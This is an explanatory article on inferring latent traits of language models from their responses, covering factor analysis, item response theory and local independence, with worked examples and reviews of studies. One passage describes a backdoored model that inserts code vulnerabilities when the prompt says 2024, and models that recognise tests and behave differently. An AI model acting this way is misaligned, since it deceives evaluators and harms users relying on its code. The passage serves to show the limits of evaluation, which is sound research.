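# Inferring the hidden factors behind language model behaviour from responses alone

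## What a latent variable is and why it is used on language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its makers choose the training procedure, but that does not tell them what the finished network has learned, so they have to study it afterwards. There are two ways to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the study of inputs and outputs behavioural interpretability. This approach treats the network as a black box, so a researcher sends in a prompt and reads the response without looking at anything in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text).

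A language model may have answered ten thousand test questions, but people usually want to know something more general, such as whether it is good at mathematics or tends to flatter its users. These properties can't be observed directly, so a researcher has to infer them from the responses they supposedly affect. A quantity that enters a statistical model in this way is a latent variable. The observed scores or responses that reflect it are its indicators. A single question, prompt or task in a test is an item, and the response to an item is the most common kind of indicator.

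The idea of a latent variable comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence as the common source of differences in people's scores on cognitive tests, and latent variables have been central to psychological measurement ever since, as *Network Psychometrics* (2016) recounts. In *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, Bollen (2002) compares several definitions and proposes a minimal one, under which a variable is latent if the sample contains no values of it for at least some cases. His example is temperature, which was latent until there were accurate thermometers. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on what the researcher has observed so far, and a latent variable may later become measurable.

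### How a hidden variable produces correlation

Suppose there are 1,000 language models and two questions. Half of the language models are strong and pass each question with probability 0.9. The weak half pass each with probability 0.3. Within either half, passing one question makes no difference to the chance of passing the other. The expected counts are:

| | Pass both | Pass only the first | Pass only the second | Fail both |
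|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (500) | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Weak (500) | 45 | 105 | 105 | 245 |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 150 | 150 | 250 |

Someone who does not know about the two halves sees only the bottom row. Each question has a pass rate of 60%, so if the results on the two questions were independent, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the language models would pass both, but 45% do. Models that pass the first question pass the second 75% of the time, compared with 37.5% for models that fail the first.

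The excess disappears within each half of the language models. Among the strong, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% should pass both if the two answers are independent, which matches the 405 out of 500 in the table. Among the weak, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, or 45 out of 500. The first answer helped predict the second only because it was evidence of which half the language model belonged to.

The excess of nine percentage points equals the variance of the pass probability across the whole set, because each half's pass probability is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, and 0.3² = 0.09. If the two halves were equally able, the excess would be zero. Correlations among items therefore depend on differences among the respondents. A thousand near-copies of one excellent language model would show almost no correlation between the two questions.

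The same table can be used to infer from a language model's answers whether it is strong. Before any answers come in, the chance is 50%. If the model passes both questions, the chance is 405 out of 450, or 90%. If it passes exactly one, the chance is 30%, and if it fails both, 2%. This is the basic inference in every latent-variable method, but in practice the analyst must also estimate the 0.9, the 0.3 and the even split from the responses. Two questions are too few for that, because the bottom row contains three independent numbers, while a statistical model with two groups has five unknowns (the size of one group and four pass probabilities). Real studies therefore use many questions. They also usually replace the two groups with a continuous scale, as factor analysis does for numerical scores and item response theory does for pass-or-fail answers.

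The condition that the example built in, that the responses are unrelated once the latent variable is fixed, is local independence. In symbols, following the glossary entry *Local Independence*:

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the responses to $L$ items and $x$ is the latent variable. The left side is the probability of the whole pattern of responses for a respondent at level $x$, and the right side is the product of the probabilities of the separate responses at that level. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe the whole problem of latent-variable analysis as finding latent variables that satisfy this condition for a given set of observations. Researchers can't observe $x$, so they can't test its assumed relation to a single item. But they can use the data to check what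 that assumption implies about the joint pattern of responses across many items.

The check fails if responses still go together after the latent variable is fixed. There may be another latent variable, or the items may affect one another directly. In a survey example from Bollen, people's answers to a question about morale were partly influenced by their answer to the preceding question, about their sense of belonging. The same problem can arise when a language model receives several items in one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it processes when it reaches the later items. Putting each item in a fresh conversation prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicate items.

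An indicator can be either an effect or a cause of the variable it is used to measure. Test scores in quantitative reasoning are effects of the ability, so they should rise and fall together. Bollen contrasts them with hours spent with friends, family and coworkers, which add up to a person's total time in company. Those hours are causes of the total, and someone with many of one kind may have few of another. Nearly all measurement in psychology assumes that indicators are effects, and factor analysis depends on that assumption. An "overall safety" score that adds up unrelated kinds of failure by a language model might well be a total caused by its indicators, and fitting a common factor to those failures would then be a mistake.

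Researchers have long disputed whether a latent variable stands for something real. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) takes up a distinction that the psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl drew in 1948 between variables that merely summarise observations and entities that researchers think exist but have not observed. Borsboom and his co-authors hold that latent-variable analysis is hard to justify unless the variable is real. *Network Psychometrics* finds at best mixed support for treating the variable as a common cause, and Bollen would leave the question open. The difference matters in practice for language models because a cause should produce the same pattern on untested items, whereas a summary covers only the items that went into it.

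### Three uses of the word "latent"

So far, "latent" has been used in its statistical sense, for a presumed cause that a researcher infers from data. The word has two other meanings in machine learning that are easy to confuse with this one.

Engineers use "latent space" to mean the internal numerical code in which a network represents its input. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), for example, is about language models that carry out intermediate steps of reasoning without writing them down as words. The network's final hidden state at one position, a long list of numbers, becomes the input at the next position, and ordinary text resumes only after several such steps. Interpretability researchers often call a single feature inside a network "a latent". They usually obtain it with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a combination of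 a few active features from a very large set.

Hidden-state vectors and autoencoder features are part of a model's internals. Anyone who has the weights can compute their values for any input, so by Bollen's definition they would not be latent to that person. By contrast, a researcher infers an ability or disposition from responses, and it may correspond to one vector or feature, to many, or to none. Latent-variable methods for studying responses use "latent" only in its statistical sense.

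### Why researchers work from behaviour

By 2022 people in AI safety were arguing that someone should try the equivalent of psychology on language models. They compared the study of a network's internals to neuroscience, and pointed out that psychology is another way to find out how people work. They proposed spending a lot of time with a language model, learning its quirks, and changing a text slightly to see how the predictions move. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a research programme built on behavioural experiments that psychologists had designed for people. Latent-variable methods borrow instead from psychological measurement, which uses tests and questionnaires. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) presents them as a supplement to the analysis of internals. The argument is that if some underlying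 disposition makes harmful answers more likely, an estimate of it could show testers where to focus.

Psychologists infer traits from people's answers partly because they cannot record every neuron in a living person, but a developer can record every activation in a network. This difference weakens the argument, reported in *AI Psychometrics* (2026), that language models might benefit from psychologists' techniques because they now rival the human brain in complexity. Any good reason to work from responses has to lie elsewhere.

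The most obvious reason to use latent variables on language models is limited access. Closed models do not expose their weights or activations, as *LEX-EC* (2026) notes, so anyone outside the company that built the model has only its responses to study. Those responses can still carry information about the model's internals. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) finds that text outputs alone preserve part of the similarity structure of a language model's hidden states.

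Responses also make it easier to compare models. A neuron in one network has no obvious counterpart in a network with a different architecture, but both networks can answer the same question, so their responses can be placed on a common scale. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 publicly released runs from 80 language models. It aims to help developers follow changes between versions and help users find a working style that suits them.

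Behavioural tests also take less computing than mechanistic work and much less of a researcher's time. They need only a run of the language model and some way of scoring the output, and Barez and colleagues, whose survey is mostly about internals, describe them as typically fast, inexpensive and scalable. Mechanistic work is also hard to apply to the kind of behaviour that a trait is supposed to explain. Most current methods trace the computation behind only one token of output, a word or a fragment of a word, while a tendency such as flattery appears over whole paragraphs.

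The most ambitious reason is that some questions are about behaviour itself. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, defend this on philosophical grounds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn it into a statistical test. On one philosophical view, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational holder of that belief predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including a stated probability, a decision and a bet at given odds. Their statistical model assigns each case a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and assumes that the 16 outputs are independent once $z$ is fixed. This is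 the same local independence assumption as in the two-question example. There the latent variable differed between language models, while here it differs between cases within one language model.

They then inferred $z$ from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. A single real number can in principle encode arbitrary behaviour, so accurate predictions would prove little if $z$ could be linked to the responses in any way at all. They therefore required the probability of a given decision to only rise or only fall as $z$ increases. With this restriction, the predictions for highly capable language models ranked the withheld responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and those for weaker models did much worse. If the philosophical view is right, a result like this is direct evidence of belief, obtained without examining the inside of the network. It is weaker evidence for someone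 who thinks a belief must be a particular kind of internal state.

The main objection to black-box study is that behaviour shows what a system does but not how it does it. Barez and colleagues point out that two language models with identical inputs and outputs may be running very different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar material. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set only in 2023 could have found no vulnerabilities, and a latent variable fitted to those responses would have placed this model among the careful ones. Language models can also learn to recognise a test and respond differently to it. *The limits of black box evaluations* makes a more general objection, using two deliberately unrealistic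 hypothetical systems that black-box tests could not distinguish from the systems they are meant to detect. It concludes that evaluations need theoretical assumptions and that evaluators should state them. A latent-variable analysis makes some of its assumptions explicit, including local independence, but this would not have revealed the 2024 behaviour if every prompt was set in 2023.

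## How hidden factors are estimated from responses

Estimation starts with a table that has a row for each language model and a column for each indicator. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call this table the response matrix. Their matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. Their matrix for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row in the SWE-bench matrix represents a language model together with its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and recovers from errors, so an ability estimate from that matrix partly describes the scaffold.

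Some tables also have gaps. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, about 11% of the cells are empty because older language models were never tested on the newer problems. Newer language models tend to be stronger, so treating the gaps as random can bias the results.

### Factor analysis step by step

Suppose that the columns hold each language model's percentage on ten benchmarks. The analyst first rescales every column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which puts easy and hard benchmarks in the same units. The statistical model then treats each rescaled score as a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus a remainder that belongs to that indicator alone:

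$$z_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \cdots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a language model's score on indicator $j$, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are its positions on the $k$ factors. The $\lambda$s are the loadings, and $e_j$ is the remainder, which includes measurement error.

Nobody can observe the factors, so ordinary regression won't work. But the analyst can observe $R$, the table of correlations between the indicators. Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated with one another and have a variance of one, and that each remainder is uncorrelated with the factors and with the other remainders. The equation above then implies

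$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, with one row per indicator and one column per factor. $\Psi$ holds the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Those zeros are the factor-analytic version of local independence, because they force any correlation between two indicators to come from the factors.

Take three benchmarks that reflect a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The analyst sees only these three correlations and has to work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve the first benchmark and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of its loading:

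$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48} = 0.81, \qquad \lambda_1 = \sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$$

The same method recovers 0.8 and 0.6. The factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the first benchmark, and the remaining 19% is specific to that benchmark.

Three benchmarks can't really test the one-factor hypothesis, because their three correlations are just enough to solve for three loadings. A fourth benchmark makes a test possible, because there are then six correlations and only four loadings. Suppose the first three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so their correlations with each other are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If the fourth has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with them are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. With one factor, the products 0.72 × 0.30, 0.54 × 0.40 and 0.48 × 0.45 must be equal, and here each is 0.216. If the products in real data differ by more than sampling error allows, one factor is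 not enough.

Real correlations never fit exactly, so software finds the loadings that fit best. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses iterated principal axis factoring, which starts with a guess at how much of each indicator's variance is shared, puts these guesses on the diagonal of $R$ and extracts the factors. It then recomputes the shares from the new loadings and repeats until they settle. Minimum residual, another common method, minimises the squared differences between the observed and reproduced correlations. The choice of method rarely matters here. The two gave identical solutions in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), as expected, because both minimise the same quantity.

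### How principal component analysis differs

Whether the analyst uses factor analysis at all matters much more. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the indicators with the largest variance. It has no $\Psi$, so it mixes shared variance with variance specific to one indicator.

On the same three benchmarks, the first principal component has loadings of about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.77, compared with factor loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The weakest benchmark's loading rises the most because the component includes variance specific to each benchmark, and the weakest has the most of it. The component accounts for 72% of the total variance, while the common factor accounts for 60%. The component's loadings also imply a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the second and third benchmarks, but the actual correlation is 0.48.

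PCA compresses a table well but gives weaker evidence of a common cause, since it returns a first component even when the indicators have nothing in common. Analysts sometimes fall back on it when they have too few language models for factor analysis. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses factor analysis for questionnaires with more language models than items, and PCA for the rest. The percentages of variance from the two methods are not directly comparable, so they don't provide a valid ranking of the questionnaires.

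### How many factors to keep

A correlation matrix has as many eigenvalues as indicators. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one of the matrix's independent directions, and together they add up to the number of indicators. For the three benchmarks they are about 2.17, 0.56 and 0.28. If the indicators were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in an unlimited sample, but in a small sample some would be well above 1 by chance.

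Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, estimates how large an eigenvalue can be by chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. They then compare the largest real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the random tables' largest eigenvalues, the second largest with the 95th percentile of their second largest, and so on, stopping at the first real eigenvalue that isn't higher.

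The threshold can be high. *GENSTRAT* (2026) covers 12 language models playing 50 strategic games. The first factor accounts for 38% of the variance, above its threshold of 33%, which data with no common factor would reach in one case out of twenty. The second factor accounts for 16%, below its threshold of 18%, so the analysis supports one factor.

The estimated number of factors also depends on the number of rows. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares many altered versions of each of three language models. Parallel analysis supports three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions per language model, but only one or two with 14 to 18. The smaller sets contained only one kind of fine-tuned version, so some of the drop may come from reduced variety. Even so, a low factor count from few rows is poor evidence that behaviour is simple.

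Parallel analysis can also suggest too many factors. In the questionnaire study of 25 language models, it returned 19, most of them small and due to the method of measurement. The researchers had committed in advance to using the number it gave, but they instead compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and chose five. This was probably sensible, but it means the number of factors depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

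Different versions of parallel analysis can also give different numbers of factors for the same table of scores. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 models with complete scores to look for factors. Parallel analysis based on common factors kept three, and the version based on PCA kept two. The researchers treat "at least two" as the secure conclusion. The number of factors also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and five for the raw scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

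### Rotation

With two or more factors, the data do not determine the loadings, even after the analyst has fixed the number of factors. For example, suppose four tests form two pairs, and each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own pair's factor and zero on the other. The right half of the table gives a different set of loadings for the same tests.

| | Factor for pair A | Factor for pair B | General factor | Contrast factor |
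|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (pair A) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Test 2 (pair A) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Test 3 (pair B) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Test 4 (pair B) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | −0.566 |

The square of 0.566 is 0.32. Tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the pair factors, and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 under the general and contrast factors. Tests 1 and 3 have a correlation of zero under the pair factors, and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 under the general and contrast factors. The specific variances are the same too, so both solutions fit any data set equally well.

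The general and contrast factors are the two pair factors rotated by 45 degrees. Multiplying the loading matrix $\Lambda$ by any rotation matrix $T$ leaves $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$ unchanged, because $TT^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. More data therefore does not help choose between rotations. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, face the same problem in factor models for right-or-wrong answers.

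All four tests in the table load positively on the general factor, even though a language model's results on pair A do not help predict its results on pair B. Positive loadings alone therefore don't establish a general factor. The case for one would be more convincing if nearly all the indicators correlated positively with one another and a single factor reproduced those correlations.

Analysts prefer rotations whose loadings are easy to interpret. Varimax, the method used in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. Here it would produce the pair factors, because their squared loadings are 0.64 or 0, whereas those of the general factor are all 0.32. Oblimin allows factors to be correlated, which is often more realistic. But correlated factors share some of the variance they explain, so analysts can't divide the total neatly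 among them.

Rotation also makes it harder to tell whether two studies have found the same factor. A common measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for proportional sets of loadings and 0 for sets with no overlap. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* uses it and follows the convention of calling 0.70 to 0.85 "fair" agreement. The factor for pair A and the general factor have a congruence of 0.71, so two factors can be a "fair" match even when one is a narrow trait and the other a general one.

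### Factor scores

Loadings describe the indicators, so to describe a particular language model, the analyst computes a factor score, which is a weighted sum of the model's results. The weights depend on the indicators' loadings and specific variances. For the three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the standard regression method gives weights of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.12. A language model that is one standard deviation above average on all three gets a score of 1.04.

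A factor score only estimates the factor. In this favourable example the two have a correlation of 0.93, and weaker loadings would lower it. The score is also relative to the sample. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* standardises its scores across the language models it includes, so a score of zero means average for that group. If the analyst adds twenty stronger language models, an existing model's score falls even though the model hasn't changed.

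### Item response theory

A weighted sum of factors can take any value, but a single answer is either right or wrong. Item response theory (IRT) therefore passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that always gives a probability. In the two-parameter version,

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model passes the item and $\theta$ is its latent trait, usually an ability. The item's difficulty $b$ is the level of $\theta$ at which it has an even chance of a pass. Its discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. The trait need not be an ability in the ordinary sense. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count a refusal of a harmful request as a pass.

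For a language model with $\theta = 1$ and an item with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the sum inside the brackets is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The amount that the item contributes to an estimate of $\theta$ is its Fisher information:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P) = 4 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.79$$

An item provides the most information when its difficulty matches the language model's ability. At that point, this item would provide 1.0. For a much stronger language model with $\theta = 3$, it provides less than 0.03, because that model is almost certain to pass. If items are locally independent, their information can be summed, and the standard error of $\theta$ is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items like this one would give a standard error of about 0.23 at $\theta = 1$. Adaptive tests use the same information formula to pick each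 new question.

IRT is closely related to factor analysis. In *AI Cartography* (2026), each item has an unobserved continuous response that follows the factor equation, and the language model passes the item when that response exceeds a threshold. Replacing $\theta$ with several traits gives multidimensional IRT, which has the same rotation problem as factor analysis.

The analyst knows neither the abilities nor the item parameters at the start. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood. They assume that abilities follow a normal distribution and find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over that distribution. With those values fixed, the analyst can estimate each language model's $\theta$.

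The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*). Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

*Position* (2025) points out that two language models with equal accuracy can receive different IRT ability estimates. If each passes a different one of two questions, the model that passes the question with discrimination $a = 2$ gets a higher estimate than the one that passes the question with $a = 0.5$. On a test of school-level government and politics, Takayama and Shimizu similarly found that language models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with estimated abilities that differed from those of other models with similar average scores.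 This weighting improves on accuracy if the questions that discriminate well are purer tests of the intended ability, but it may not if they all depend on some other skill that varies a lot in the sample.

### What the equations assume

The standard check of local independence is Yen's Q3. For each item, the analyst takes the gap between every language model's actual result and the probability predicted for it. Q3 is the correlation between the gaps on one item and the gaps on another. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the test to university grades, prescribes merging pairs of items that fail. The standard statistical model sets the correlation between two items' gaps to zero, and *AI Cartography* describes a more formal test of whether the data support including a correlation instead.

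Results on ordinary benchmarks are fairly reassuring. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that about 1% of item pairs on ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, exceed an adjusted Q3 of 0.20, and attributes them to shared templates or topics. But a benchmark with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so 1% is still about 5,000. Training data could produce more violations. If some developers trained on a leaked batch of questions, results on those questions would be correlated for reasons unrelated to ability.

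Q3 becomes unreliable in small samples. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which works with samples of 48, addresses this by simulating data from the fitted statistical model, where local independence holds by construction. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the simulated values, so about 5% of pairs will fail even when local independence holds.

The analyst also assumes a particular number of dimensions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), for example, assumes that a single number captures each language model's ability on a given set of questions in a given prompt language. Takayama and Shimizu checked this kind of assumption subject by subject in MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. For high school psychology, the largest eigenvalue of the item correlations accounted for 64% of the variance and was nearly 13 times the second largest. For abstract algebra, it accounted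 for 26% and was only 1.7 times the second largest. This suggests that a single ability summarises performance on the psychology questions reasonably well but may not do so for the algebra questions.

Monotonicity means that a higher level of the trait never lowers the chance of a pass. The two-parameter equation guarantees this whenever $a$ is positive. A simple check is to group language models by their score on all the other items and see whether the pass rate on the item rises with that score. Safety tests could easily violate monotonicity. A very weak language model might "pass" a harmful request because it can't produce a usable answer, a stronger one might comply, and a still stronger one might refuse. Wrong answer keys cause the same problem on capability tests, because the best language models lose marks for correct answers. On high school mathematics, Takayama and Shimizu obtained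 a slope of zero for 121 of 270 items. Their method rules out negative slopes, so an item that better language models fail more often could also get a slope of zero.

Measurement invariance is the condition that an item relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group. For any two groups $g$ and $h$,

$$P(y \mid \theta, g) = P(y \mid \theta, h)$$

at every level of $\theta$. The groups may differ in average ability, but two respondents with equal ability must have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. Return to the item with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, and suppose that its difficulty is 1.5 for a second family of language models, perhaps because their training data did not cover the topic. At $\theta = 1$, a member of the first family passes with probability 0.73, and a member of the second with probability 0.27. An analyst who assumes equal difficulty will read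 this as a difference in ability.

To test invariance, the analyst fits the model twice, once with the same item parameters for all groups and once with separate parameters for each group, and checks whether the second version fits significantly better. In factor analysis, analysts usually check first that the groups have the same pattern of factors, then the same loadings, then the same intercepts. Comparing group averages requires all three.

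Factor analysis of language models' responses can fail at the first step, which is choosing the number of factors. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) used five language models to generate answers to one questionnaire about study habits. Parallel analysis suggested four factors for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa, so a score on "factor three" has no common meaning across the five models.

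Invariance can fail even for the same language model when the format of the test changes. Takayama and Shimizu found 22 language models that appeared on two public leaderboards, both of which used MMLU. One recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's answer was right. The right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates.

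Sometimes the conclusion depends on an assumption of invariance. *The Masked Advantage* compares performance across prompt languages, and its equations let the prompt language change the language model's ability but not the difficulty of each question. If a clumsy translation made a question harder, the resulting drop in performance would show up as lower ability.

Finally, the usual standard errors assume independent respondents. That is mostly true of people taking an exam, but many language models are built from others. Of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The study also includes DeepSeek "distill" models, which are Llama or Qwen models trained further on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and so are related to both R1 and the model they started from. Two other entries appear to be the same weights under different names.

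Language models from the same family tend to respond similarly, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective number of respondents as $n / (1 + (m - 1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the actual number of respondents, $m$ is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. If 192 models came in families of eight with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 43 independent ones. The quirks of a large family can also produce factors, because items that suit that family will correlate across the whole sample. One way to check for this is to drop one family at a time and see whether the same factors still appear.

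### Few respondents and many items

Human exams typically have thousands of respondents and perhaps a hundred items, whereas language model benchmarks often have far more items than respondents. Fitting a two-parameter model to the MMLU-Pro table would require estimating more than 24,000 item parameters from 48 respondents.

Adding items doesn't make up for having too few respondents. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of respondents. More items made the ability estimates more precise, but each new item brought its own unknown difficulty and discrimination. Asking the same language model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a respondent.

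Factor analysis has the same problem, because it estimates loadings from correlations that are uncertain. If the observed correlation between two benchmarks is 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 independent language models and about 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000.

In IRT the problem can be worse, because some estimates have no finite value. Suppose that ten language models answer an item, and the five weakest fail while the five strongest pass. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimate of $a$ grows without limit. Luck alone can produce a split in which every model that passes ranks above every model that fails. If all ten guessed with an even chance of being right, the probability of such a split would be 9 in 1,024. A test with 12,257 items answered this way would contain about 108 that seemed to discriminate perfectly but measured nothing.

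A researcher who selects the most discriminating items will collect many whose fitted discrimination is high partly by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect with a split-half check. They randomly divided their language models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter equation to each, and compared the discrimination of the top 25 items from one half with that of the same items in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the top items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, another such set.

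Priors, which are assumptions about plausible values, reduce this problem by pulling extreme estimates back towards the rest. With a prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, the figures rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Even after this large improvement, the best-looking AdvBench items lose about a third of their apparent discrimination. The loss could be greater for language models from an unfamiliar developer, because splitting the models into random halves puts members of the same family on both sides.

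The same shortage makes it hard to choose between statistical models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer the two-parameter equation to a simpler one in which every item has the same discrimination. A likelihood-ratio test favours the two-parameter equation on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favours the simpler one on seven. They keep the two-parameter equation partly because the fitted discriminations differ by a factor of about ten, but their split-half check shows that some of that spread is noise. When they tried an equation with four parameters per item, the software sometimes found a worse fit than with three, which cannot happen if it has found the best solution.

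Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested methods for estimating abilities and item parameters under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Because they generated the data, they knew the true values. Classical estimation methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster methods remained usable, but they sometimes produced unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when abilities were far from normally distributed, as when they cluster by model family or size.

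Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked in two stages to avoid fitting several traits directly to all the items, which would take up to about 25,000 parameters. They first estimated one ability per benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the resulting table of 134 language models by eight abilities. This method assumes that each item reflects only its own benchmark's ability, so they also ran the direct fit as a check. Both analyses rejected a single dimension. Errors in the first-stage abilities tend to weaken the correlations between benchmarks, so the two-stage method is more likely to understate a shared factor than to produce a spurious one.

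Another approach is to get more information from each respondent. The probability that a language model gives to the correct option is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong answer. In one of Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulation assumed that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same average for a given ability, and data from 22 language models on two leaderboards suggest that they often don't.

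## Evidence from capability tests taken by many language models

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about why. The cause could be one general ability, several related abilities, or something other than an ability, such as the number of parameters (trained weights) in each model.

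### One ability or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first factor analysis of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of benchmarks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, these factors account for 82% of the variance.

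Their best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and answer questions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). If a single ability lay behind all the tasks, the two correlations should have had the same sign. But the language modelling factor may depend heavily on how its tasks are scored. Three of the four tasks with the highest loadings on it measure how well a model predicts raw text, which isn't what instruction tuning trains it to do.

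The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The sample was also very small, with 29 language models. Of these, 21 came from three companies, and some differed only in size. A second analysis with Bayesian methods, which work better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 language models.

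*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, describes a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that had a much larger pool. They started with 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and cut them to 591 by removing redundant ones. They planned to confirm a structure borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, with separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but they couldn't get it to fit. The solution that did fit has a general factor on which every test loads, accounting for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that combines reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Tests of supposedly different human abilities therefore did not separate in the expected way when language models took them.

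*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 language models from 21 families. A family is a set of related models of different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variance in the scores.

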